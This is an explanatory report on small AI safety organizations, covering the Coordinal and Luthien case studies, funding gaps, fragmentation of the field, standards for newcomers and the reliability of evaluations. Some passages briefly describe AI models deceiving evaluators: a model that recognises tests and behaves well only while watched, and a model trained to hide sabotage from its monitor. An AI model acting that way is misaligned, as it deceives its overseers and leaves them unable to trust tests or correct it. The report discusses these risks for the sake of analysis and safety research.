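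Working alone, Mehta made a final effort on two projects. One was improving the system's performance on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. In a month, and with about $30,000 of computing, Mehta raised the system's average score from 0.547 to 1.624, excluding outliers. The system produced results on six of the seven tasks without exploiting flaws in the scoring. The other project was an app meant for anybody to use, but a friend who tried it in mid-February couldn't work out what to do.

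Mehta was burned out by then and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving had shown interest in an organization that would use AI agents to repeat published research, so Mehta sent the funder a one-year budget of $1 million, a quarter of it for computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April, saying the team had too little research experience. METR, which created RE-Bench, suggested that Mehta apply for a job there, but Mehta did not pass the work trial.

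Coordinal still exists on paper. Its code is there, its investor's agreement still holds if it ever restarts, and Mehta does contract work.

### Grants that are too small

Mehta concluded that a grant too small for the work may do net harm, because it lets founders continue but not finish. After computing and contractor costs, less than half of the $125,000 remained for pay. Over six months, that is at most about $5,200 a month each for two people in the San Francisco Bay Area.

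Suppose a prototype needs $400,000, and its two founders would give up after three months without funding. A $125,000 grant keeps them going for 15 months, but they still can't finish. The field has then lost the money and an extra 24 person-months of work by capable people. That is a serious loss if the founders would otherwise have joined existing safety teams. It is a small one if they would have spent the year applying for jobs, and they have learned a lot.

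The examples of Wiser Human and Luthien suggest that limited funding does harm mainly when the founders can't or won't reduce the scope of their work. Wiser Human used its grant for one set of tests and finished them. Luthien's nonprofit spent about $164,000, 87% of it on people, and released a working product.

Coordinal could have done the same. The $30,000 benchmark result was its most convincing work, and the AI model behind it came out in May 2025, only weeks after the investment. By the time Coordinal had the result, newer models had matched or beaten the scores. Mehta now thinks this work should have come six to ten months earlier and the platform later, if at all. The money was enough for the experiment but not for the platform.

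A funder can reduce this danger by asking what the smallest useful result would be and how much it would cost, then funding all of it or none. For the two friends, that result might be three sabotage tests and one outside team's assessment of them.

### Lessons about partners and numbers

Mehta regrets not splitting sooner or working alone from the start, and thinks funders ask for a co-founder partly to hedge their own risk. But when a solo founder leaves, nobody is there to carry on. Anchor Research had one founder, and it seems to have stopped when that person went back to independent research. Jai Dhyani also started Luthien alone, but later brought in Scott Wofford, who could take over the software when Dhyani left.

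Mehta also regrets refusing to estimate how much Coordinal's work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and blames ego. A reader objected that such figures are arbitrary and too imprecise to guide decisions. Founders can avoid the dispute by estimating things that someone can check, such as how many hours a researcher saves when a system repeats an experiment. Mehta could have measured that with two or three volunteers and learned much earlier that people couldn't use the app.

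### How organizations usually end

Funding often determines when a new organization ends. A failed grant renewal does the most damage when founders apply late. Mehta was spending about $5,000 a month of personal savings during six-month waits without hearing from funders. In early 2026, about a year after it started, Luthien was still waiting for the IRS to confirm its charitable status. Luthien (2026) explained that it was forming a public benefit corporation because grants moved more slowly than its market and because Seldon Lab's program required a for-profit.

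Burnout tends to coincide with funding problems. Mehta was running Coordinal, doing research engineering and building cloud systems, which are normally three people's jobs, while also looking for funding. Mehta had mentally moved on before Coefficient Giving refused funding, so a grant at that point might not have saved Coordinal, though from outside such an ending can look like the result of a rejected grant.

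Sometimes a frontier lab's product makes a new organization's idea redundant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, absorbed one of Mehta's early tools and later gained features that duplicated another.

Luthien ended the same way, though it had a better product. It built a proxy, a program that sits between an AI tool and the company that runs the model and can block, change or reroute what passes between them. Most applications reach models through a few such connections, so a safety layer there could cover many applications at once. Dhyani's *Developing AI Control for Immediate Real-World Use* describes how that advantage shrank. Many users moved to a few general tools, which gained their own controls, such as lists of permitted actions. The labs also extended their monitoring. Then Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions through outside software, and Luthien could no longer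 promise customers that the proxy wouldn't get their accounts suspended.

Safety teams at labs had told Luthien that its approach seemed important. Asking future users is only partial protection, since the people who like an idea may work for the company that will build it. Dhyani called this one of the best ways to fail, because the labs were now running the kind of controls Luthien had wanted to see. Much of the work would have happened anyway, though, which lowers Luthien's counterfactual impact.

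A larger group may also absorb a small one. This can end well if the whole team moves and continues its work, as the two automation projects did for a while when they became Coordinal. Perhaps more often, an employer hires one person. If a lab hires both of the friends but not their engineer, the engineer is left with only the organization's name and website. Anyone who receives such an offer should ask whether it covers the whole team, who will own the code and whether they can still publish results that embarrass the new employer. A group that judges labs in public loses its independence when it joins one, even if its members keep doing the same work.

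An organization can also survive while its purpose changes. In the 5050 program, Mehta saw that investors preferred ordinary security products, and that safety startups seeking serious money had to give up much of their vision. Netholabs changed more, from protecting human agency to building general intelligence. Founders can slow this kind of change by writing down which changes of purpose would make them return unspent grants. Luthien gave its founders shares with seven times the normal votes, and its charter includes a board seat for a guardian of its mission. It has postponed filling that seat, so for now the protection depends on the founders.

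### Closing well

The friends should decide in advance how much money they need to shut down the organization. Two months' pay for three people, with taxes and insurance, comes to $75,000, and final accounts might cost another $10,000. That is more than the $55,000 reserve in their budget, so they should start closing when their bank balance falls to about $85,000, even if a funder may still say yes.

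Founders who are closing an organization should tell the staff first and then the funders, who have to agree on what happens to unspent grants. Whatever a US charity has left after paying its debts usually goes to another charity.

Converting a nonprofit into a company takes as much care as closing one. According to Luthien, Apollo Research had warned its funders since 2023 that it might become a public benefit corporation. When it announced the change in January 2026, it had an outside firm value its intellectual property, paid the nonprofit a fair price for it, and reserved two board seats for independent directors who would protect the mission. Luthien contacted every supporter of its own nonprofit and dealt with each one separately. Luthien's new company raised money from investors and used none of the donations.

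Users need to know who will maintain the work. Dhyani publicly explained that three different things were called Luthien and said who was responsible for each. The friends' tests would also need a named owner, because a monitoring test that nobody updates could give a lab false confidence. If no one will take over the tests, the friends should publish the code and state clearly that it is out of date, unless the tests could help someone hide sabotage.

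An honest public explanation helps the next founder and can help its writer. Dhyani published the reasons for leaving Luthien and a detailed breakdown of its spending. Mehta showed the account of Coordinal to both former co-founders before posting it and left out the details of their disagreements.

Within a few months, Dhyani raised about $205,000 for Separatrix, a new project on cooperation between people and AI systems, according to Manifund's records. Mehta is still deciding what to do next and is leaning toward advocacy or using AI for philosophy. Mehta is pessimistic about starting organizations under the current funding system.

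## Whether many small organizations fragment the field

A field is fragmented when its people, money and work are spread across so many organizations that they achieve less than they would in fewer, larger ones. A long list of organizations doesn't prove this, since people may only be trying many ideas. Two of the eleven organizations in Catalyze Impact's pilot had nearly the same plan and merged within months, but most organizations with similar plans stay apart.

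### What separate organizations cost

The fullest case against small groups comes from Gooen (2023), in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*. Gooen ran a two-person nonprofit, was writing about effective altruism as a whole, and warned that the post was quick and tentative. Applied to AI safety, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every organization needs accounts, insurance, a board and somebody to raise money, however few people it employs.
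2. Similar groups compete for the same few senior researchers, so some groups have none.
3. People share findings and tools less often across organizations than within one.
4. Funders have more applicants to assess with the same small staff.
5. Groups with separate boards and funders find it hard to act together, even when they agree.

The second step has the best support. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found the same shortage of senior researchers that Zurek describes.

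Resolution, a new nonprofit with a $160 million grant, argues that progress depends on how often researchers in different areas talk to each other. If superintelligent AI arrives in three years, two organizations that compare notes every six months will have six exchanges before then, while colleagues who meet weekly will have about 150.

Gooen's example for the fifth step is Amazon, which built the first version of its Prime service in under two months, largely because its chief executive could move the right people onto it. Nobody can reassign people that way across ten nonprofits. An employee who wants to switch teams has to resign and apply elsewhere, which often takes two to six months or more. Small nonprofits are also slow to close. One that loses a funder usually spends months trying others, as Coordinal did, whereas a large organization can end a project and reassign its staff.

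In the comments, a manager of a small organization gave the example of ten organizations that each get a six-month grant for one researcher. Each can offer only a short contract, whereas one organization with the same money could hire five or six people for a year and pass the work on when somebody leaves. Another commenter replied that funders could solve this by making longer grants, without merging the organizations.

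### Ten groups of four, or one group of forty

The table compares the yearly cost of ten charities with four staff each to that of one charity with forty. The figures are invented but use the same pay and bookkeeping costs as the friends' earlier budgets. Each person costs $150,000 a year, including taxes and insurance.

| Yearly cost | Ten groups of four | One group of forty |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, payroll and tax returns | $140,000 | $60,000 |
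| Insurance and registrations | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Audit | $0 | $25,000 |
| Staff time spent running the organization | $1,500,000 (10 people) | $900,000 (6 people) |
| Total | $1,700,000 | $1,010,000 |
| People left for research | 30 | 34 |

The large group saves only $90,000 on paperwork. Most of its advantage comes from having four more researchers, which gives it 13% more research time. The small groups would do better if separation made each of their researchers more than about 13% more productive. The large group's advantage also depends on having few managers. If it needs nine instead of six, its forty people include 31 researchers, only one more than the small groups combined.

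Security could change the result. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold some of their best models from outside groups that haven't invested heavily in protecting them. Suppose that suitable security costs $500,000 a year whatever the size of the organization. One group of forty would pay about 8% of its payroll. The same forty people split into ten groups would pay $5 million in total, almost as much as their payroll, so most groups would go without and lose access to the models. For research that depends on the newest models, security is a much stronger reason to combine than bookkeeping.

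### The case for staying separate

Research is uncertain, so funding one approach is risky. If each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of a major breakthrough, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten pursue the same idea and succeed or fail together, the probability is 10%. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans, a sociologist who studies scientific teams, advises funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many smaller, largely disconnected efforts, because most will fail.

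Separate groups can also disagree with powerful organizations. Resolution, though itself an example in favor of large organizations, stayed outside the frontier labs partly so that it could speak out loudly if it finds only obstacles to making AI safe. It also thinks most safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches.

Keeping organizations separate limits the damage from a scandal. According to Gooen, the collapse of FTX affected every project housed by the charity Effective Ventures, including those with no other connection to FTX. Gooen responded that size alone can't be the problem, since the Gates Foundation manages about 1,600 employees.

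Larger organizations are also harder to coordinate, which, as Wache observed, partly explains why existing ones grow slowly. A reader of Gooen's post added that founders work harder because the organization feels like their own. Another quoted a 2023 paper by Akcigit and Goldschlag, which found that when an established firm hires an inventor, the inventor's earnings rise by 12.6% and their innovative output falls by 6% to 11%, compared with inventors hired by a young firm. Gooen suspected that the measure of output misses inventions whose influence comes from a large firm's reach.

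If the figure applied to AI safety, it would cancel between roughly half and most of the 13% gain in the example. But inventors in firms aren't safety researchers, and the comparison is between established firms and young ones, which need not be tiny.

The case for merging also weakens when someone has to name the organizations that should merge. Angelina Li, a commenter, spent ten minutes going through a list of groups connected with effective altruism and found fewer sensible mergers than expected. Some groups served different countries, and others had similar missions but disagreed about how to achieve them. Rohin Shah pointed out that the list left out most small AI safety groups, so nobody had yet tried the exercise on them.

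### Many organizations, one funder

The case for independent bets holds only if the groups are independent. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and if its staff prefer three approaches, ten groups may pursue only those three. The chance of a breakthrough in the earlier example would then fall from 65% to 27%.

Funders also often become leaders or advisers of the groups they support. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt to map the whole field for MATS in spring 2026. The researcher kept seeing the same names and found one person listed in a senior position at four organizations. The explanation was innocent, as the person had funded many safety groups for years.

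Gooen asked whether two rival organizations with the same funder differ much from two rival teams under one employer. One difference is that a manager can change a team's work every week, while a funder usually judges a group's work when its grant comes up for renewal. A group can therefore spend a year on an idea its funder dislikes, but probably not three. If the field has only one serious funder, it can pay for ten boards and ten sets of accounts and still largely follow one group's judgment. Founders can check how much their largest funder shapes their plans by asking which ones they would change if it left.

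### Where the organizations are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organizations, including teams at AI companies and universities, with their estimated staff in September 2025. The table leaves out three that have closed and one that appears twice.

| Main topic | Organizations | Staff | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 15 | 200 | 13 |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 | 6 |
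| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 12 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 4 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 33 |
| Twelve other topics | 19 | 89 | 5 |

Of the 66 organizations, 38 have five or fewer staff, but they employ only about a fifth of the people. The 23 with at least ten staff employ nearly three quarters, so most people in technical AI safety don't work in tiny groups.

Evaluation looks the least fragmented, with three large groups, so the complaint about a "5th evals company" has little support here. Language model safety looks the most divided, but eight of its 14 entries belong to AI companies or universities, which already pay for payroll and insurance. The other six employ 20 people between them and look like the obvious candidates for a merger, but their research differs. One builds lie detectors for language models, another studies hidden backdoors, and a third tries to make models more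 compassionate toward all sentient beings.

The number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year and their total staff by 21%, according to curves fitted to the data since 2010. The average organization therefore shrank by only about 2% a year, too slowly to suggest that the field is fragmenting.

The compiler searched for organizations with the help of an AI tool and estimated staff numbers from websites, and readers named many groups missing from the list. The missing groups are probably mostly small, so the true share of tiny organizations may be higher. But some tiny organizations exist only as websites. The researcher who mapped the field for MATS found many whose sites had a statement of the problem and contact details but no sign of further work.

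### Team size and discovery

The best-known evidence for small teams is Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. It found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small ones disrupted them. The measure compares three groups of later papers:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

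F is the number of later papers that cite the original paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the sources. A high score means later researchers used the paper and stopped going back to its sources.

Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that long reference lists distort this score. Suppose that 40 papers cite a new paper, 30 of them without citing any of its sources, and that 60 others cite only the sources. The score is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. If the new paper had listed more sources, more of the 40 would have cited at least one of them, and more other papers would have cited only the sources. If 20 papers cited only the new paper, 20 cited both it and its sources, and 160 cited only the sources, the score would be zero, though the paper's ideas would be the same.

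Larger teams cite more sources. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists matched those of single authors, larger teams became more disruptive. A new measure that scores a paper against one source at a time gave the same result in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. It was also better at identifying recognized breakthroughs such as Nobel Prize–winning work.

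In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin (2025) had earlier defended the original finding, arguing that small teams' contributions can take a decade or more to gain recognition and that a five-year window misses them. Huang and Xie's reversal also holds over 30 years, which weakens that defense. Their result covers only scientific papers, so it doesn't settle whether Wu and colleagues' findings for patents and software hold.

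None of this research compares organizations. A four-author paper can come from a 400-person institute or from three tiny nonprofits working together. Founders who cite the 2019 finding as a reason to start a small organization are therefore relying on a disputed result about team size.

*Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) covers 398 biology groups in the UK. A group twice as large published only about 48% more papers, probably because the leader contributed so much. Over five years, a group produced about 10 papers plus 1.9 for each member besides the leader. At that rate, ten groups of four would produce about 158 papers and one leader with 39 staff about 84, though the second figure is a guess because the largest group in the data had 31 people. Group size had almost no effect on citations.

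This favors having many leaders, but they don't each need their own organization. By this formula, a charity of forty people with ten capable leaders would also produce about 158 papers. If the field has only five such leaders, merging the other five groups into theirs adds no leaders, so it helps only if junior researchers do better with a leader than without one. That seems likely, but the biology data can't show it because every group had a leader.

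Some groups may also be too small to work effectively. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviewed earlier studies and found a minimum effective size of roughly five to eight people, but no conclusive evidence that groups gain from growing much larger. The friends' team of three is below that range, which is a good reason for them to work near other researchers.

Research done in response to crises shows a similar pattern. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) examined more than 1.5 million such papers. Impact rose with team size, but more slowly as teams grew, so going from four authors to eight added about as much as going from 20 to 40. The pattern varied considerably between crises.

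### Sharing buildings, tools and policies

A shared building lets organizations exchange ideas while staying separate. Constellation compares the organizations on its seven floors in Berkeley with Silicon Valley companies, which benefit from having experienced people and funders nearby.

A natural experiment suggests that even small differences in distance matter. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied a technology hub whose managers had assigned offices to 251 startups without regard to who wanted to sit near whom. According to NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a startup within 20 meters of another was about 3 to 3.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a web technology that the other already used. Between 21 and 30 meters, the effect appeared only when the two shared a common area. Adopting software isn't the same as learning to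 do research, but organizations in a seven-floor building probably need shared meals as much as they need to share the building.

Constellation doesn't offer fiscal sponsorship or back-office services, so its residents still pay most of their own fixed costs. It could reduce one of the largest of these costs by helping residents share secure computers, if AI companies accepted that arrangement.

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes shared offices in more cities, such as Seattle, Atlanta and Montreal. These would let experienced people who can't move join the field, and would make the field less uniform. The post argues that British and Californian priorities already differ in a useful way. It also acknowledges that good organizers are scarce, that an office can help a community grow only if one already exists, and that drawing people away from Berkeley or London might do net harm.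 A local group could rent a few desks first and lease an office only when the desks are regularly full.

Shared tools cost less than offices. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* observes that AI safety has nothing like CERN, the European physics laboratory where many universities share equipment none could afford alone. Groups can start by publishing tests in a common format. If the two friends do this, a lab can run their sabotage tests alongside everyone else's without learning a new system. But someone has to be paid to maintain shared tools, and openness can conflict with security. Resolution hopes to share its research software with other organizations but doesn't know whether the labs' conditions for access will allow it.

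Coalitions help groups act together without giving up their independence. One example is the Alignment Project, which AISI leads and OpenAI helps to fund. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, has funded four projects through it (CIFAR, 2026). Applicants write one proposal instead of several, and funders don't each have to search for projects separately. But one rejection can rule out several funders at once.

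Policy groups have a harder time working together because they can agree on the danger and still want different laws. Still, a coalition doesn't need many resources. According to the mapping notes, the China AI Safety and Development Association brings together several existing institutions to represent China abroad and advise the government, with no staff and almost no budget. It reportedly has government support, which gives members a reason to cooperate that American advocacy groups lack. Funders of the American groups could give them a weaker reason by paying for a joint campaign.

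### Mergers

Mergers remove duplicated costs most thoroughly. Researchers in Chicago studied 25 nonprofit mergers completed between 2004 and 2014. *Nonprofit Mergers That Work*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that both sides said they were better off in 22 of them (88%). The researchers interviewed people who had led the mergers and had reason to think well of them. They also looked at failed attempts, but the 88% covers only completed mergers.

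According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016), the organization being absorbed opened the discussions in 60% of the mergers in the same study, so most weren't hostile. A board member was the main advocate in 85% of the mergers, and donors paid the costs in 44%. A tiny AI safety group whose board consists of the founder's friends may have nobody willing to suggest a merger.

Kellogg School of Management (2016) reported that the expected wave of mergers after the 2008 recession never came. Mergers take time and money, suitable partners are hard to find, and combining two staff cultures can take longer than expected. Gooen adds that nonprofits, unlike companies, can't easily pay executives generously to give up power.

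Financial trouble makes organizations more willing to merge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Matchmakers Help Charities Find Merger Partners* reports that 18% of an alliance of 150 youth charities were negotiating mergers or acquisitions at a time of strain. AI safety funding is growing quickly, so founders currently have little reason to look for a partner. Funders who want mergers could pay for the legal work and a year's salary for the leader who steps down.

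Resolution, the field's most important recent consolidation, brought together researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus, a startup that MATS cites as an alumni success. It aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its research directors will choose their own topics, hire their own people and report to Geoffrey Irving, an arrangement meant to keep the advantages of small teams. But Resolution doesn't plan to hire early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that this may reduce their opportunities, so this kind of consolidation doesn't help most rejected applicants.

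### New teams inside old organizations

Gooen would prefer that established organizations set up "labs divisions", where new teams try ideas with the host's legal and administrative support. A team whose idea fails can move to other work, and one that succeeds can become independent later. This would suit the friends, since they could test demand for sabotage tests without forming an organization.

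Few organizations have the managers to host a new team. Gooen replies that a new organization needs a good board instead, which is often harder to find than a good manager. Another reader warned that a risky project can endanger its host's money, so hosting suits research better than protests or lobbying. Funders could make hosting more attractive by paying for the extra manager as well as the team.

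### What harm would look like

Duplicate work alone doesn't show harm, because a result is more reliable when two teams reach it independently. It would be more worrying if teams said they would have chosen a different project had they known about each other's work. A funder could ask 50 grantees about this a year after their grants began. If ten said yes, a fifth of the projects would have been poorly chosen for lack of communication, and a shared register of plans would be an inexpensive first remedy.

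Testing whether small organizations waste talent requires comparing independent four-person teams with four-person teams inside larger organizations, with equally experienced leaders and similar budgets. After two years, outside researchers would rate the teams' results without knowing which team produced them. If the independent teams did clearly worse, that would be evidence that fragmentation does harm. If they did equally well despite spending a quarter of their time on administration, the benefits of independence would roughly make up for the lost time.

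The comparison should also record how much the teams' ideas differ, because a set of slightly weaker groups with more varied ideas may still be more likely to produce a breakthrough. It should also note which teams were refused access to the labs' newest models on security grounds. If these refusals become common among small groups and rare among large ones, funders will know that separation is doing harm without having to wait two years.

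## Whether new organizations lower the field's standards

New organizations may speed up dilution by hiring people whom established ones turned away. Dilution is a fall in the average skill or understanding of a field's members as it takes in newcomers quickly. Research may also get worse if founders choose problems because they are easy to fund, and evaluations may get worse if a testing company needs to please the lab whose models it tests.

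In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd recalled an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement around AI safety because it would dilute the field. Kidd admitted to not really understanding the concern, and noted that the frontier labs went on to double or triple in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

### Filtering newcomers

Kidd thought that funders and advanced programs such as MATS could protect quality by keeping their own standards high, however many beginners entered the field. Online forums could moderate more strictly, and funders could cut grants as a last resort. Kidd also expected growth to be worthwhile even if it lowered the average quality of researchers. For example, if 100 researchers each produce 10 units of useful work and another 100 join who produce 6 each, the average falls from 10 to 8 but the total rises from 1,000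 to 1,600.

That example assumes the newcomers don't make the first 100 less productive. Habryka thought they would. Rejected applicants stay around, and some believe the field owes them a place. They learn what selectors look for and imitate it, which makes every signal of talent less reliable. In the worst case, Habryka warned, organized groups try to weaken the field's judgment so that they can get in. Habryka compared this to elite universities, where people who would not have gotten in decades ago now press for easier admission and higher grades.

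Even if no one games the application, a filter admits more weak people when more of them apply. Suppose a program accepts 80% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones. With 100 strong and 500 weak applicants, 24% of the people it accepts are weak. If publicity brings 50 more strong applicants and 1,500 more weak ones, that share rises to 45%. If the weak applicants then learn to imitate the strong ones and 10% of them get through, the share reaches 63%. Raising the bar helps only if selectors can still tell the two groups apart, and MATS's own review found that applications were a weak guide to mentors' later ratings.

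Kidd had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards, but acknowledged that it might come with time. There are signs that employers now have to defend their filters against applicants who try to get past them. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, the evaluation group runs applicants' attachments through software that detects AI-written text, and for some roles it gives low priority to applications that seem almost entirely machine-written. It may also require applicants to take coding tests on camera and show a government ID. Cheap AI tools are a simpler explanation for these attempts than resentment.

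The speed of growth also matters. One commenter compared dilution to "Eternal September", the period after 1993 when new users joined internet discussion groups faster than they could learn the groups' customs. If nobody leaves a field that grows by 25% a year, one-fifth of its people will have joined in the past year. Kidd's goal of a field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years would raise that share to between 25% and 44%.

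### What the MATS figures can show

Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Habryka was astonished and thought the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse for several rounds. He said that by the end of a recent program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, a claim Kidd called incorrect.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
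|---|---|---|
| MATS accepts a shrinking share of applicants | Competition is tougher | More people are trying to game the process |
| MATS accepted 27% of would-be mentors for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022 | MATS can choose better mentors | The figure doesn't measure fellows |
| Fellows score higher on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test | Fellows program better | Applicants practice more for the test |
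| Mentors give fellows higher ratings | Fellows do better research | Newer mentors mainly want machine learning skills |
| More fellows find jobs afterward | Employers value them | Labs are hiring more engineers of every kind |
| Habryka's conversations with fellows | Fellows understand the risks less well | The impression may come from an unusual group |

Kidd and Habryka were largely measuring different things. Kidd said that mentors had shifted from theory toward experiments, and that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy documents, which Kidd considered an improvement. MATS had often tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few fellows took part. Habryka put little value on additional machine learning skill and wanted people who understood the whole problem. So technical skill has probably risen, while the proportion of fellows with a broad view of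 the risks has probably fallen.

A commenter who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programs thought quality had slipped slightly, with fewer outstanding people in the later round, but recalled more very weak fellows in the earlier one. They said some fellows in the later round seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. Another commenter suggested that the first programs had attracted people who had cared about AI safety for years, and that few such people were left to recruit.

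MATS could test this with records it probably already has. It could compare ratings from only those mentors who taught in several rounds, as Habryka asked. It could also have outside readers grade old and new application essays without seeing the dates. Neither test would show whether the field has gotten worse, because MATS is one of its most selective programs and dilution would appear first in less selective organizations.

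### Easier problems

Skilled people can still lower the quality of a field's research by working on the wrong things. One commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems and replacing them with people whose work was easy but useless. Kidd replied that the accusation concerned two mentors, whom MATS had turned down after consulting a committee of experts and past fellows. The commenter confirmed this and called MATS the best-run organization they had come across, but still thought most of the field had its priorities wrong.

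No test of skill can settle that disagreement, because it is about which problems matter. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wished that the typical safety researcher chose far more ambitious problems, and blamed jobs and funding, an explanation that doesn't depend on newcomers being weak. Braun guessed that one researcher with an unusual long-term project could earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at a lab. Grantmakers also struggle to judge projects with nothing to show in the short term. Braun added that Coefficient Giving seemed to be trying to correct this, and that narrow projects are valuable too, especially for beginners.

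A new organization can escape this pressure if its founders and funder agree to pursue an unpopular idea. But founders who start one because they can't find a job have little money or reputation, so they have more reason than most to choose work that produces quick results.

### Safety founders who sell training environments

Habryka predicted that young founders would mostly end up selling training environments to frontier labs. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of the field, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety.

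Former staff of the research group Epoch founded Mechanize. Welcome to the Jungle's *Mechanize*, a profile on a jobs site, gives the company's mission as providing the environments, benchmarks and data that will allow "the full automation of the economy". Mechanize doesn't present its products as safety work. Its founders are an example of people leaving the field with skills they gained there, whereas Habryka worried mainly about founders who still believe they are reducing risk.

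Two companies compared with 150 organizations is a little over 1%, but the count is a weak measure of harm. Kidd listed the companies from memory and was sure there were other startups that made things worse. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, so nobody should expect many examples yet. The count also gives equal weight to a three-person nonprofit and a company with several lab contracts.

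Habryka offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one to two years. Habryka also proposed that a small panel judge in five years how seven organizations Kidd admired had turned out. The seven included the interpretability company Goodfire and the AI Underwriting Company. Kidd didn't take up either offer in the thread.

The market has grown since then. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the business for Epoch's newsletter in early 2026 and found a growing number of specialized startups. Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026, according to the data vendor Synaptic. But most founders in this business may have no connection with AI safety, and nobody appears to have counted those who do. So neither side has clearly won the first bet, and the panel couldn't decide the second bet until late 2030.

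The temptation is financial. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a news report that Barber and Denain cite. That is nearly twice what philanthropic funders gave to the whole field of AI safety in 2025. A single task usually sells for $200 to $2,000, and exclusive use costs four to five times as much. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

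Suppose the two friends have 100 sabotage tests. Each consists of a task, a simulated workplace and a grader that scores the result, so a lab could also use it for training. At $2,000 each, the tests would bring in $200,000. An exclusive sale might bring in $800,000 or more, which is above the friends' budget for a year. But a model trained on the tests may pass them because it has learned the tests. If the lab rewarded runs in which its monitor raised no alarm, it could even train the model to hide sabotage. An exclusive sale would also prevent anyone from using the tests to compare labs.

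Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, calls this "getting pulled sideways" in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). A company starts by selling safety evaluations, then its customers also ask for capability evaluations and training environments, which turn out to be more profitable. Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning, since there is always some argument that the profitable choice will help safety later, such as that selling environments might pay for more safety research. That can be true, but Hobbhahn thinks it is very hard to tell when.

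Not everyone thinks these sales do harm. The commenter who defended some environments as a way to make models more honest thought their main drawback was that AI companies would look more careful than they are. Habryka agreed that a few environments, such as those for training monitors, might be useful. The friends could make this choice easier by deciding, before a lab makes an offer, to keep some tests private and never sell them for training.

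### How much harm a small organization can do

Cleo argued that an AI safety organization can do as much harm as good, as part of a case for cautious founders. Risk pays off for investors because they can't lose more than they invest. If ten startups each have a 10% chance of returning 20 times the investment and otherwise return nothing, an investor who puts $1 million into each spends $10 million and can expect $20 million back. But if ten safety organizations each have a 10% chance of doing great good and a 10% chance of doing equally great harm, their expected benefit is zero, and funding more of them doesn't raise it.

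Cleo also referred to the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project goes ahead if even one of the groups able to start it misjudges it. If ten groups independently consider the same bad idea and each has a 10% chance of thinking it good, the chance that at least one acts on it is about 65%. The same arithmetic makes ten independent groups more likely than one to achieve a breakthrough.

Kidd thought a small startup could hardly add much to the existing push for AI capabilities, but wondered whether Mechanize and Calaveras might be exceptions. Kidd also thought the field should do more to support the few competent founders who care deeply about AI safety, even if founders should be cautious.

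Kidd's argument is good about speeding up AI, because a company of ten that sells tasks to labs adds very little to an industry that spends billions. But it doesn't cover the harm a small group can do when others trust its work. If a lab, a government or an insurer relies on the group's test and the test is bad, ten people can affect the release of a model that hundreds of millions use.

### When a weak test reassures people

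Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model would sabotage its users' work. An evaluation company's test catches 30% of such models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance falls only to about 15%. But if the public thinks the test catches 90% of such models, people will put the chance at about 2.4%, roughly a sixth of the true figure, even though the company reported its result truthfully.

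Tests of this kind get weaker as models improve. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a model that can deceive and recognize tests could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterward. In September, Apollo argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. It would gain business from this, but its point about timing applies whoever does the testing.

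Evaluators depend on labs for access. Most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Labs grant further access voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts, and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Some labs use outside evaluators without naming them. The time evaluators get before a release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. A founder who needs access to a lab's next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

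Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current work at the lowest. That work includes METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

### Who pays the evaluators

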